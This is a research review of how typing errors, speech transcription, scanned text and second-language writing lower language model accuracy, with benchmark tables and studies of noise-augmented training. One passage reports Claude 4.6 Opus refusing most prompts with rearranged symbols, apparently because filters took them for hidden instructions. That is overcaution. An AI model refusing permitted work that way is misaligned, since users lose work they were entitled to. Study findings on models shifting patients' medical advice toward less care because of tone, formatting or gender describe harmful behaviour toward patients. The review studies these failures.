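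The Korean results show the same effect for one model. When typing slips put letters out of order, EXAONE 7.8B's scores fell by a relative 12% on four-choice exam questions and 19% on mathematics problems without answer options. Correcting for guessing raises the drop on the exam questions to 26%. Qwen3 4B, however, still lost slightly more on mathematics after the same correction.

The gap between mathematics and other tasks also seems smaller when typos are few and numbers stay intact. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five open models of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters with six kinds of typing slip, such as hitting a neighbouring key or repeating a letter, but left numbers unchanged. Averaged over the six slips, accuracy fell by 2.4 points on grade-school arithmetic, 2.9 on TruthfulQA (a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions),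 1.4 on Python programming and 1.2 on a set of hard science questions.

### Frontier models

The most direct evidence on leading commercial models comes from an August 2026 test by Zhu and colleagues. They took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering reading, physical common sense, sentence completion and arithmetic, and damaged 10% of the words. They ran GPT-5.4 twice, once with extended reasoning off and once with it set to high, which made the model work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The table shows average accuracy.

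| Model | Clean | Keyboard slips | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4, no extended reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, for comparison | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on clean text, but typos lowered both models' scores by about the same amount. Keyboard slips lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points with extended reasoning and by 9.3 points without it. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps.

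The sample is too small to settle that. If the four runs are independent, the standard error of the 5.4-point difference is about 3.5 points. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller because each run used the same questions. The effect was reversed on the common-sense questions, where keyboard slips lowered scores by 16 points without extended reasoning and by 8 with it. On sentence completion, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning scored 3 points higher with swapped letters than with clean text, which suggests how much scores vary by chance. When Hu and colleagues scored identical clean questions twice with their open models, 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

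Swapped characters lowered GPT-5.4's arithmetic score by 15 points without extended reasoning and by 23 points with it. Part of that drop may come from swapped digits, which no reader could correct.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (April 2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues report much smaller losses for two leading models. Their benchmark uses artificial transformations instead of natural errors. A program rewrites AIME problems in 13 ways, such as spelling each word backwards, alternating the letters of two problems or laying the text out in a zigzag. In nearly every case the prompt explains how to undo the change. Averaged over all the transformations, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus.

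Claude's drop came largely from refusals. It declined most of the prompts with rearranged symbols. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that its safety filters mistook these prompts for attempts to hide forbidden instructions. A refusal is still a failure for the user, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't read the text.

Open models did much worse. Qwen3 30B lost 47% on average and the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron lost 53%, and some models scored zero on the transformations that break words into single letters. Even Gemini scored only 65% when the text ran up and down the page, compared with 99% when it ran back and forth across it.

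The benchmark is weak evidence of how models handle ordinary typing errors, because GPT-5.4 used its highest reasoning setting and had instructions for decoding the text, which people who mistype a question don't provide. It does show that the strongest models can rebuild badly scrambled text when the prompt explains how it was scrambled. GPT-5.4 appears to be the newest commercial model with published results on typing errors, so their effect on models released in the second half of 2026 is unknown.

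### Whether extended reasoning helps

Results from open models contradict the GPT-5.4 finding. Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B on the same 164 arithmetic problems with its reasoning mode on and off. Lee and Lee compared direct answers with answers that followed written-out reasoning. The table shows how many points each model lost to typos.

| Model and test | Error | Direct answer | With reasoning |
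|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, four benchmarks | Keyboard slips | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4, four benchmarks | Swapped letters | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, arithmetic | Neighbouring key | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, arithmetic | Random letter | 7.3 | none measurable |
| Qwen3 4B, Korean exams | Letters out of order | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| EXAONE 7.8B, Korean exams | Letters out of order | 5.8 | 4.9 |

Hu and colleagues attribute Qwen3 8B's recovery to how much of the original question survives. Typing errors leave most of the question's tokens in place, so the model can work out the damaged words from the rest. Protecting the numbers from errors would also help, because the model could then in principle recover every damaged word. That may explain part of the disagreement over arithmetic, but it can't explain why GPT-5.4 lost 23 points on sentence completion with extended reasoning and 6 without it, since that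 task rarely depends on numbers.

The size of the gap is also a misleading guide to whether to turn reasoning on. Reasoning widened the gap for Qwen3 4B on Korean exams, but the model's accuracy on the noisy questions still rose from 46.4% to 47.5%. A.X-3.1-Light, a Korean model in the same study, improved from 46.2% to 52.1%. In these tests, reasoning improved accuracy on noisy questions even where the relative drop was larger, except for GPT-5.4, which was less accurate on questions with keyboard slips when it used reasoning.

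*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tested models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Reasoning models were less robust to noise than other models in most settings. In their reasoning, they often failed to filter out the noise and invented information that made it seem sensible. The noise was broader than typing errors and included faulty output from the tools, but the same habit could do harm with typos, for example if a model builds an argument on a misread word.

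### Size, clean accuracy and training data

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more robust, partly because they measure robustness differently. The multilingual study supports the claim that larger models are more robust if the measure is relative drop, but not if it is points lost. Lee and Lee found that EXAONE 7.8B lost more than the 2.4-billion-parameter version when letters were out of order. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, September 2026) compared models with up to 14 billion parameters on text with typos in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words, and found no clear link between size and robustness.

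These studies cover a fairly narrow range of model sizes, in which differences between developers' methods can matter more than size. The advantage of larger models is easier to see over a wider range. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, keyboard slips lowered the arithmetic score of Llama 3.3 70B by about one point, while the open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters lost between 7 and 18 points.

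Clean accuracy is also an unreliable guide to how well a model handles typos. In July 2026, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals compared 41 open models on matching a user's request to an action, such as setting an alarm (*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*). Their noise test used 500 requests to a voice assistant, with 60 possible actions. Qwen2 7B Instruct had the best clean score, 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points to typos. Its successor, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, lost 1.3 points.

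The gap matters less in practice than the ratio suggests. With typos, the first model scored about 60.1% and the second about 61.1%, which is too close to separate with 500 requests. The researchers used only one random set of typos, so the 1.3 figure could be due to chance. A developer who expected noisy input would have no strong reason to prefer either model, and the less robust one did better on clean input.

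In the same comparison, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost 25.9 points to typos, but the models could write only 20 tokens, and a smaller model of the same type used them all before giving an answer. The larger drop may therefore reflect the token limit as well as misreading. Converting the requests to lower case caused a drop of exactly zero in all 28 of the models that did reasonably well on clean text, probably because the requests were already in lower case. If so, the test did not measure the effect of missing capitals.

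*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI agents with higher accuracy on clean input can lose more accuracy when the input is flawed, though the flaws it tested were misleading evidence and missing conditions rather than typos.

Exposure to misspelled text during pretraining is a plausible explanation for the differences between models that size and accuracy on clean text do not explain. In *LANTERN*, Phi-3.5-mini had the largest drop on MMLU, 10.6%. Kodavali and Singh say the likely cause is that its developers relied on synthetic text and filtered web pages, which may contain few errors. They did not test this hypothesis, and one of their results counts against it because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct declined by a similar amount but is not known for synthetic training data. Phi models also differ from the others in size, tokenizer and tuning.

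Zhao and colleagues found that models coped better with realistic typos than with random changes to letters, and suggest that such typos may have appeared in the models' pretraining data. Hu and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference. Hitting a neighbouring key lowered scores by 3.1 points, while typing an arbitrary letter lowered them by 3.6. They offer another explanation, that letters next to each other on the keyboard rarely occur together in English, so these slips are less likely to form a plausible but wrong token.

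A direct test would give misspelled questions to identical models trained on filtered and unfiltered text, such as those of Mohri and colleagues.

### The loss at realistic error rates

Most of these experiments use far more errors than people make. In tests by Hu and colleagues, accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words contained errors, then fell steeply. When every word contained an error, the most harmful types of error lowered arithmetic accuracy by 30 to 40 points. In their main test, the average relative drop in accuracy across all six types of error and all six benchmarks was 3%.

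Zhu and colleagues found much larger losses at low rates. With errors in 5% of words, their four open models lost on average 7.7 points to keyboard slips and 8.8 to swapped letters (relative drops of 10% and 12%). The errors could also change numbers, but that can't account for the losses on tasks with few numbers. Their results also vary with the set-up. With keyboard slips in 10% of words, Llama 3.1 8B lost 18 points on arithmetic in the main experiment but only 5 in a smaller one on prompt length. With swapped letters, it lost 28 points in the main experiment and 1 in the smaller one.

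A rough estimate of the share of correct answers lost to typing errors in everyday use is the share of messages that contain an error multiplied by the relative drop in accuracy on those messages. About one in eight of the saved prompts of Pister and colleagues contained an error, as did 9% of typed WhatsApp queries. If the share is one in eight and the drop is between 3% and 12%, typing errors make between 0.4% and 1.5% of otherwise correct answers wrong.

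This estimate is for open models of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues warn that their figures do not apply to the strongest commercial models. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning had relative drops of 5% to 10%, which fall in the same range, but these come from the 100-question tests, with errors in 10% of words. A typical message with a typo has fewer errors than that, so the true loss is probably lower.

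Losses also vary widely around the average. Someone who types carefully loses almost nothing, while someone who makes several errors per message, as some second-language writers do, may get many more wrong answers. Errors are especially harmful when several fall in the same word. Hu and colleagues found that three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one error in each of 50%, because models often cannot recover a word with three errors.

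## Speech recognition, scanned pages and second-language writers

Typing errors mostly damage the spelling of single words. People also dictate questions, search scanned pages and write in languages they are still learning, and each of these produces different errors. The table shows one question in six forms. The first four come from *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021), and the last two are invented.

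| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | What has a Lama determined to do? |
| Retyped by a person | WHat has a Lama determied to do? |
| Spoken, then transcribed | what has a llama determined to do |
| Translated by a person, then back by a machine | What is a llama determined to do? |
| Printed, then scanned | What has a Larna deterrnined to do? |
| Second-language writing | What a Lama has determined to do? |

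A speech recogniser picks words that fit the sound, so its mistakes are usually real words, which a spelling checker accepts. It also tends to leave out punctuation. Programs that turn scanned images into text confuse similar shapes, such as "m" and "rn", and can lose the layout of the page. A learner of English may spell every word correctly but leave out "the" or use an unusual word order.

### Spoken and translated questions

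Ravichander and colleagues added noise to 1,190 SQuAD questions in three ways and left the Wikipedia paragraphs clean. Three people read the questions aloud, and Google's speech recogniser transcribed the recordings. Three people retyped the questions without seeing what they were typing. The researchers also used Google's translator to turn existing professional translations of the questions, in ten languages, back into English. The table shows F1 scores.

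| Model | Clean | Retyped | From German | Spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 68.3 | 66.9 | 57.6 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 81.8 | 80.0 | 67.1 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 73.6 |

Spoken input hurt performance by far the most, partly because the recogniser got 31% of words wrong, while the typists got 7% wrong. BERT and RoBERTa performed equally well on clean questions, but on spoken ones BERT lost 17.5 points and RoBERTa lost 10.8.

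Missing punctuation explains part of the loss. When the researchers removed only the punctuation from the clean questions, BERT lost 5.1 points. They also examined 50 questions that BERT answered correctly from the written text but not from the speech transcript. Of these transcripts, 28% were meaningless, 14% differed from the original only in punctuation, 12% contained invented material and 10% had lost a name. Only 4% had swapped a word for one that sounds the same. Tests that replace "their" with "there" therefore cover a small part of the problem, and they make it look mild because a large model can often handle such swaps.

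A speaker asked how many Panthers defense players were selected for the Pro Bowl, an American football game. Google's recogniser transcribed this as "how many Santa's defense players selected for the Pro Bowl", and another produced "how many pantols the tent places were slected for the probol". Nobody could recover the question from the second transcript, so it falls outside the definition of noise, although the original question was clear.

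Synthetic voices make the problem look smaller. When a computer voice read the questions, the recogniser got only 17% of words wrong and BERT lost 7.6 points. Simulated typos made the problem look larger, because the program corrupted about a quarter of the words, far more than the typists did.

Every model's score also varied substantially between speakers when four people with Indian, Russian and Scottish accents read the same 100 questions. With computer voices, the models did best on an American accent, for which the recogniser was optimised, and worst on a British one. Recording conditions differed between the human speakers, so the results can't be used to rank accents, but they show that two people can ask the same question and get answers of different quality.

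The effect of translation depended on the source language. BERT's score fell by 6% for questions translated from German and by 16% for those from Thai. "What type of Lord is Doctor Who?" came back from German with "gentleman" in place of "Lord", and from Hindi with "deity". The researchers examined 100 Hindi questions that BERT got wrong only after translation. In 31% translation had changed the type of question, and in 10% it had reversed the roles, so that a question about which market the Grainger Market replaced became one about which market replaced it. Another 30% were acceptable paraphrases, so those errors came from BERT rather than the translation.

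Speech recognisers and language models have both improved since 2021, so the sizes of these losses are out of date. Errors still pass from one program to the next in the same way in any system built in stages.

### Requests to a dialogue system

Many assistants sort a request into an *intent*, such as playing music, and pick out *slots*, such as the artist's name. Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, tested a BERT model on seven kinds of variation common in real conversations with such systems. The table shows the model's results on ATIS, a collection of requests about air travel.

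| Change | Example | Intent accuracy | Slot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | book a flight from San Jose to NYC | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| Abbreviation | book a flight from San Jose 2 NYC | 85.5 | 78.0 |
| Capitals | BOOK A FLIGHT FROM SAN JOSE TO NYC | 72.2 | 22.7 |
| Misspelling | book a flite from San Jose to NYC | 97.4 | 86.5 |
| Word form | start booking a flight from San Jose to NYC | 97.4 | 94.7 |
| Paraphrase | can you book me a flight from San Jose to NYC | 77.8 | 89.8 |
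| Punctuation | book a flight from San Jose to NYC. | 98.9 | 87.8 |
| Synonym | reserve a flight from San Jose to NYC | 76.8 | 91.0 |

Across ATIS and a second collection, the changes lowered intent accuracy by an average of 13.5% and slot F1 by 18.9 points. Some of the test sets were small (the one for abbreviations had 99 requests), so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Misspelling 15% of the words hardly affected intent recognition, but capital letters made slot labelling fail almost completely, because the training requests were mostly in lower case. ATIS also has no punctuation, and adding it lowered the slot score by almost seven points. In NoiseQA, removing punctuation lowered performance. Whether adding or removing punctuation harms a system therefore depends on its training text.

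The paraphrases and synonyms are correct English, so they are not noise. A model that loses 21 points when "reserve" replaces "book" has probably learned the wording of its training requests too closely.

### What a pipeline loses

A voice assistant built in stages is a *pipeline*, in which each program receives only the output of the one before. Call the intended question *X*, the sound *A*, the transcript *T* and the answer *Y*. The *mutual information* I(X; T) measures how much the transcript reduces uncertainty about the question. Information theory gives a limit known as the data-processing inequality:

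$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;T) \le I(X;A)$$

When an earlier stage discards information about the question, later stages can only guess it from context. A document may help the answering model guess, but anything else the model learns about the question must come from what the earlier stages kept.

The evidence needed to correct an error is often split between stages. Suppose the recogniser gives "Santa's" a probability of 55% and "Panthers" 45%, and passes on only "Santa's". The answering model can detect that the question is about football, which might make "Panthers" 100 times as likely as "Santa's". Combining both pieces of evidence would give odds of about 82 to 1 for "Panthers". But the transcript doesn't include the recogniser's probabilities, so the answering model has no indication that "Santa's" was doubtful or that "Panthers" was a close second.

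"Lama" and "llama" show the reverse case. They sound alike, so the recogniser can't tell from the recording which spelling is correct. The paragraph about Tibet could show that "lama" is meant, but the recogniser doesn't have access to it.

The choice of recogniser can matter as much as the choice of answering model. Ravichander and colleagues also ran the recordings through Kaldi, which writes a placeholder for words outside its vocabulary. About half of Kaldi's transcripts contained at least one placeholder. BERT's F1 was 43.6 on Kaldi's transcripts, compared with 67.1 on Google's transcripts of the same recordings.

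Models that take in sound or page images directly avoid this hand-off. Companies that store extracted text for later search still depend on it.

### Scanned pages

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image of a page into text. It typically makes errors by confusing characters that look alike, such as "rn" and "m", "0" and "O", or "1" and "l".

Layout errors are harder to spot because every word may be correct. Suppose the left column of a contract reads "The tenant must pay / rent by the first" and the right column reads "The landlord must / repair the roof", with slashes marking line breaks. A program that reads straight across the page produces "The tenant must pay The landlord must rent by the first repair the roof". Tables have the same problem when a number gets separated from its row label.

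Scanning errors can hide a page from keyword search, which finds a page only if the scanner read the query word correctly at least once. If the scanner misreads each word with probability *e*, independently, and the query word occurs *n* times on a page, the search misses that page with probability $e^n$. At a word error rate of 10%, it misses one page in ten when the word occurs once, but only one in a thousand when it occurs three times.

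The terms people search for in old records, such as names and invoice numbers, often occur only once. At a character error rate of 2%, a ten-digit number is read correctly only 82% of the time ($0.98^{10}$), and context can't correct the errors because one digit is as plausible as another. This estimate assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic because a program that misreads a letter in one typeface tends to misread it throughout the document.

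Tao and colleagues found that misspelled queries also make embedding search worse, even though it doesn't need an exact match. Scanning puts wrong characters in the documents instead of the queries, but the tokenizer breaks up the words in the same way.

When a language model answers questions from pages returned by a search, failing to retrieve a relevant page does more harm than misspellings in the text. A large model may well read "deterrnined" correctly, but only if the search returns the page.

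### English as a second language

Second-language writing can contain spelling errors, unusual phrasing or both. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, tested the two separately. They put errors into the instruction to translate but left the text to be translated and the names of the languages unchanged. One misspelled version began "Tranzlate dhiss from", and one with simplified phrasing began "You translate this text to". They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on three language pairs, with 500 passages each.

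The researchers measured how similar each altered prompt was to the original and correlated this with translation quality. A high correlation means that quality fell steadily as the prompts became less similar to the original.

| Kind of error | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.77 |
| Spelling by sound | 0.75 |
| Informal wording plus spelling errors | 0.65 |
| Common spelling errors | 0.49 |
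| Simplified phrasing plus spelling errors | 0.44 |
| Informal wording | 0.44 |
| Simplified phrasing | 0.18 |

Spelling errors lowered translation quality, while simplified phrasing had little effect and even improved the translations for one of the four base prompts. The correlations measure how closely quality followed the errors, not how many points the models lost, but the choice of base prompt mattered more than most realistic errors.

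Many of the lower scores came from models ignoring part of the instruction. These models added explanations, repeated the source sentence or answered in the wrong language, while the translation itself often stayed much the same. Some models translated correctly even when random errors made the instruction unreadable, probably because they could infer the task from the language names and the source text.

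Because of that redundancy, errors in translation prompts do unusually little harm. Arithmetic problems have less redundancy, since their wording includes relations such as "twice as many as". Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, used a program to rewrite the questions of six benchmarks in the style of beginning English learners, each with one of eight first languages. They then added typing errors with MulTypo, the program from the 12-language study of typing errors, and tested four models on the clean questions, on each change alone and on both together.

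The table gives results for grade-school arithmetic, calculated from their scores. The second-language figures are averages over the eight first languages, and the typo figures are for the highest typo rate, 70%.

| Model | Clean score | Points lost, second-language style | Points lost, typos | Sum of the two | Points lost, both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 19.6 | 5.8 | 25.4 | 26.6 |
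| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 20.2 | 6.6 | 26.8 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.2 | 21.5 | 19.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 19.4 | 18.8 | 38.2 | 36.2 |

On arithmetic, the effects roughly add up. On other tasks, the combined loss depends on the task and the model. On MMLU, Llama lost 11 points less than the sum of the separate effects, while the other three models lost about as much as the sum. On a test of open-ended conversation, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek lost more than the sum, but another language model scored the test, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters.

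Adding the points lost to each change is a crude way to predict their combined effect, because a model can get each question wrong only once. If the two changes acted independently, the combined score would be the clean score multiplied by the share that each change leaves. For Llama, second-language style left 75% of the clean score and typos left 76%, so both together should leave 56%, a score of about 43. The actual score was about 41. At the highest typo rate, all four models scored two to four points below this prediction. At the lowest rate, 10%, none fell short by more than a fraction of a point. A plausible reason is that odd phrasing gives a model less context for working out misspelled words, which matters only when there are many of them.

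Much of the 20-point loss from second-language style may come from the program that rewrote the prompts, rather than from a failure to understand learners' English. Human raters compared a sample of the rewritten prompts with the originals and judged that only 60% to 73%, depending on the first language, kept both the meaning and the key information. GPT-5.2 averaged 77% on the rewritten arithmetic problems, so the program's changes could account for most of the loss. The share of prompts left intact is uncertain, however, because raters judged 92% intact in a different sample with typos added at the 10% rate.

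The differences between first languages need the same caution. GPT-5.2 scored 87.4% with French-style rewriting and 71.7% with Arabic-style rewriting, but a program did the rewriting, using a set of rules for each language. Liu and colleagues didn't test writing by French or Arabic speakers, and they say their results do not establish discrimination against second-language users.

### Patient messages

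Wrong answers about health can harm patients, who often write when they are ill or in a hurry. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) cites an older estimate that 14% of health searches contain typos, close to the rate of one in eight found in saved prompts.

In the best-known test, *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) at MIT altered about 200 messages, which were either questions from cancer patients or Reddit posts asking for medical advice. They gave the messages to GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. They excluded cases in which the patient's sex would matter medically. Another model then checked whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician or have tests.

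The researchers tested nine changes to the text: typos, extra spaces, all lower case, all capitals, added exclamation marks, uncertain wording ("maybe", "I think"), colourful wording ("wow", "really"), swapped gender and removed gender. The models' answers vary from run to run even on identical text, so the researchers subtracted that variation. The table shows the remaining effect of six of the changes on advice to manage at home, in percentage points.

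| Change | Advice changed | Changed to less care | Wrongly changed to less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

In the study, the advice changed in one direction or the other 7 to 9 percent of the time. MIT News' summary, *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reported that range as an increase in suggestions to self-manage. Changes towards managing at home rose by about 5 percentage points on average, and by about 4 points for patients who needed more care. The 5-point figure may overstate the net rise because it leaves out changes in the other direction. Typos alone made the advice less consistent without clearly pushing it towards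 less care. Ordinary typos can also change whether a model refuses a request.

Gourabathina and colleagues found that models made about 7% more errors for female than for male patients when messages contained extra spaces. With most of the changes to the messages, the models were also more likely to stop advising women than men to see a clinician, including when a visit was needed. The researchers then removed the gender markers, asked each model to guess the patient's gender and found similar differences between the patients it took for men and for women. The models may have been responding to writing style or to something else in the message.

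In a separate test, the models diagnosed cases from medical exams and dermatology. Every change, whether a swapped gender or a few typos, lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. That such different changes caused similar losses suggests that part of the drop may come from something the altered runs had in common.

To find out whether people are as sensitive as models, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, showed 800 cases to 36 medical students and four models. Changes of gender and tone affected the models' recommendations more than the students'. But when GPT-4 had turned a case into a conversation and then a summary, the students recommended managing the condition at home over 30% more often, while the models' advice hardly changed. The summaries may have left out or played down symptoms, and the students couldn't see the original. The study did not test typos,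 and students are less experienced than practising doctors.

Joshi's results look more reassuring. The study tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT on sorting short texts by sentiment, classifying medical abstracts and answering questions about medical notes. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 combinations, and fell by 5% or more in the other 119 (44%). The table breaks down 72 of the combinations by the kind of change.

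| Change | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Words that sound alike | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Only removing words caused the worst drops. Some of the improvements are little evidence of understanding. For example, one abstract described gallbladder cancer, which the answer key counted as a digestive disease. The model labelled it a tumour until the researchers altered key terms such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", and then its label matched the key.

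The two studies don't contradict each other, because Joshi counted correct labels and answers while the MIT team counted changes in advice. Those changes can cancel out in an average. On the patient messages, overall accuracy barely changed even though individual patients got different advice.

Together, the two studies roughly separate the causes of failure. In both, typos made answers less reliable but rarely disastrous. Tone had the largest effect on medical advice, though a language model wrote the colourful and uncertain versions and may have changed more than the tone. Formatting is harder to classify, because writing in lower case doesn't change the symptoms but still moved the advice towards less care almost as much as colourful wording did. Missing information did the most damage in Joshi's tests, and no model can be expected to restore a symptom that the patient left out.

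Models also differ in which of these affects them. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o coped well with missing details but lost accuracy when the prompt confidently stated someone else's wrong opinion. Gemini 1.5 Flash depended more on having the patient's full medical history.

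## Training on noisy text and correcting the input

Large language models repair many typing errors on their own, but small models and search systems repair far fewer. Developers can train the model on text that contains errors, or they can correct the text before it reaches the model. Most of the groundwork for both methods comes from research on machine translation between 2017 and 2021.

### Translation systems and misspelled text

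Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English with three systems. Nematus reads subwords made by byte-pair encoding, and char2char reads and writes single characters. charCNN works with whole words but builds each word's vector from its letters, using filters that scan six letters at a time.

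The standard score for translation is BLEU, which compares a system's output with a human reference translation. Let $p_n$ be the share of *n*-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, *c* the length of the output and *r* the length of the reference. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor lowers the score of outputs that are too short. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. A good translation can use different words from the reference, so even good systems score far below 100.

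The researchers added four kinds of synthetic noise. They swapped two neighbouring letters ("nosie" for "noise"), shuffled all the letters except the first and last, shuffled all the letters, or replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. For natural noise, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and from essays by language learners, then replaced each word with a recorded misspelling if they had one. The table shows BLEU scores for German.

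| System | Clean | Natural errors | Swapped letters | Keyboard slips | Fully shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| char2char | 30.0 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| charCNN | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 |

The two systems with access to single letters still did badly on noisy text because they had learned only from correct spellings. People cope much better. A German speaker who had never seen the well-known scrambled paragraph about reading scrambled words translated it without trouble, while charCNN produced a sentence about "a little bit of crude oil".

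The error rates in the 2017 tests were far higher than in ordinary writing. Natural errors replaced about 40% of the German words, and the keyboard noise put an error in every word. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) examined ten collections of real writing and found that the share of words and punctuation marks corrected by annotators ranged from 4.7% for students writing in their native English to 22.1% for people learning Czech. The 2017 scores therefore show how badly the systems could fail rather than how they performed on typical text.

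Translation has also improved a lot since then. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* cites a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 was the most robust to misspelled text of the language models tested and came close to human readers.

### Robustness is specific to the training noise

Belinkov and Bisk then trained charCNN on noisy text, keeping the correct English translations as the answers. In the notation used for noise earlier, noise-augmented training looks for the model that minimises

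$$(1-\alpha)\,R_P(f) + \alpha\,R_{P,C'}(f)$$

where α is the share of training examples with errors and *C′* is the program that inserts them. Users produce their errors by a different process, *C*. Training on *C′* helps them only if what the model learns from the program's errors also applies to theirs.

The French results show that it often doesn't. Each row of the table shows results for a version of charCNN trained on a different kind of text.

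| Training text | Clean | Fully shuffled | Keyboard slips | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Fully shuffled letters | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard slips | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Mixture of the three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of noise almost eliminated the drop in scores from that kind but did not help with the others. A simpler model, which represents a word by the average of its letters' vectors, showed the same pattern. After training on keyboard slips, it scored 29.8 on keyboard slips and 13.2 on natural errors. After training on natural errors, it scored 27.5 on natural errors and 5.3 on keyboard slips.

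Training on a mixture of noises gave charCNN the best average score but lowered its score on clean text by 5.6 points. The simpler model could not learn the mixture and scored about 3 on every kind of text. Belinkov and Bisk suggest that charCNN could learn it because its 1,000 filters can specialise in different kinds of error. The filter weights they inspected are consistent with this.

The scores for training on natural errors are probably too high. The training and test errors came from the same list of recorded misspellings, which averaged 2.7 per French word, so many of the test misspellings had already appeared in training. A user's new misspelling would be harder for the model.

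The researchers also examined about 40 of the natural German errors to see why synthetic noise had not prepared the models for them. About a third were phonetic spellings, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third left out a letter. None of the four kinds of synthetic noise produces either type of error.

### Better synthetic noise

Natural errors are hard to collect for every language and group of users, so it would be valuable to generate useful errors automatically. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, found that simple random errors can work. During training they left 60% of words alone and gave each of the rest one random error, split equally among deleted, inserted, replaced and swapped letters. They inserted new errors each time the model saw a sentence, so the model could not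 memorise them. The test errors came from Wikipedia edits and learner essays, and the model had seen none of them. The table shows BLEU scores for German.

| Words misspelled in the test | Clean training | Noise-augmented training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |

At the highest error rate, noise-augmented training recovered 50% of the score lost to noise in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than a point in every language. With 2.4% of words misspelled, a rate closer to a careful typist's, the gain was only 0.2 points, partly because the model trained on clean text had lost only 1.5 points.

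Most of the improvement came from deleting letters. Leaving deletions out of the mixture lowered the German score from 23.3 to 15.0, while leaving out swaps lowered it by only 0.3 points. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions matter because they change the distances between the remaining letters, so the model cannot rely on exact positions. All four of Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noises preserve word length, which probably explains why they failed to help with natural errors. Deletion also resembles natural errors, since a third of the German ones omit a letter.

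Náplava and colleagues estimated the kinds and frequencies of errors from corrected writing in four languages. Their program adds errors in accents, capitals, spelling, word endings, punctuation, spacing and word order to text at those rates. They trained a grammatical analyser at different noise rates and tested it on standard Czech text to which the program had added errors at the rates of four groups of writers. The analyser did best when the training rate was close to the group's real error rate.

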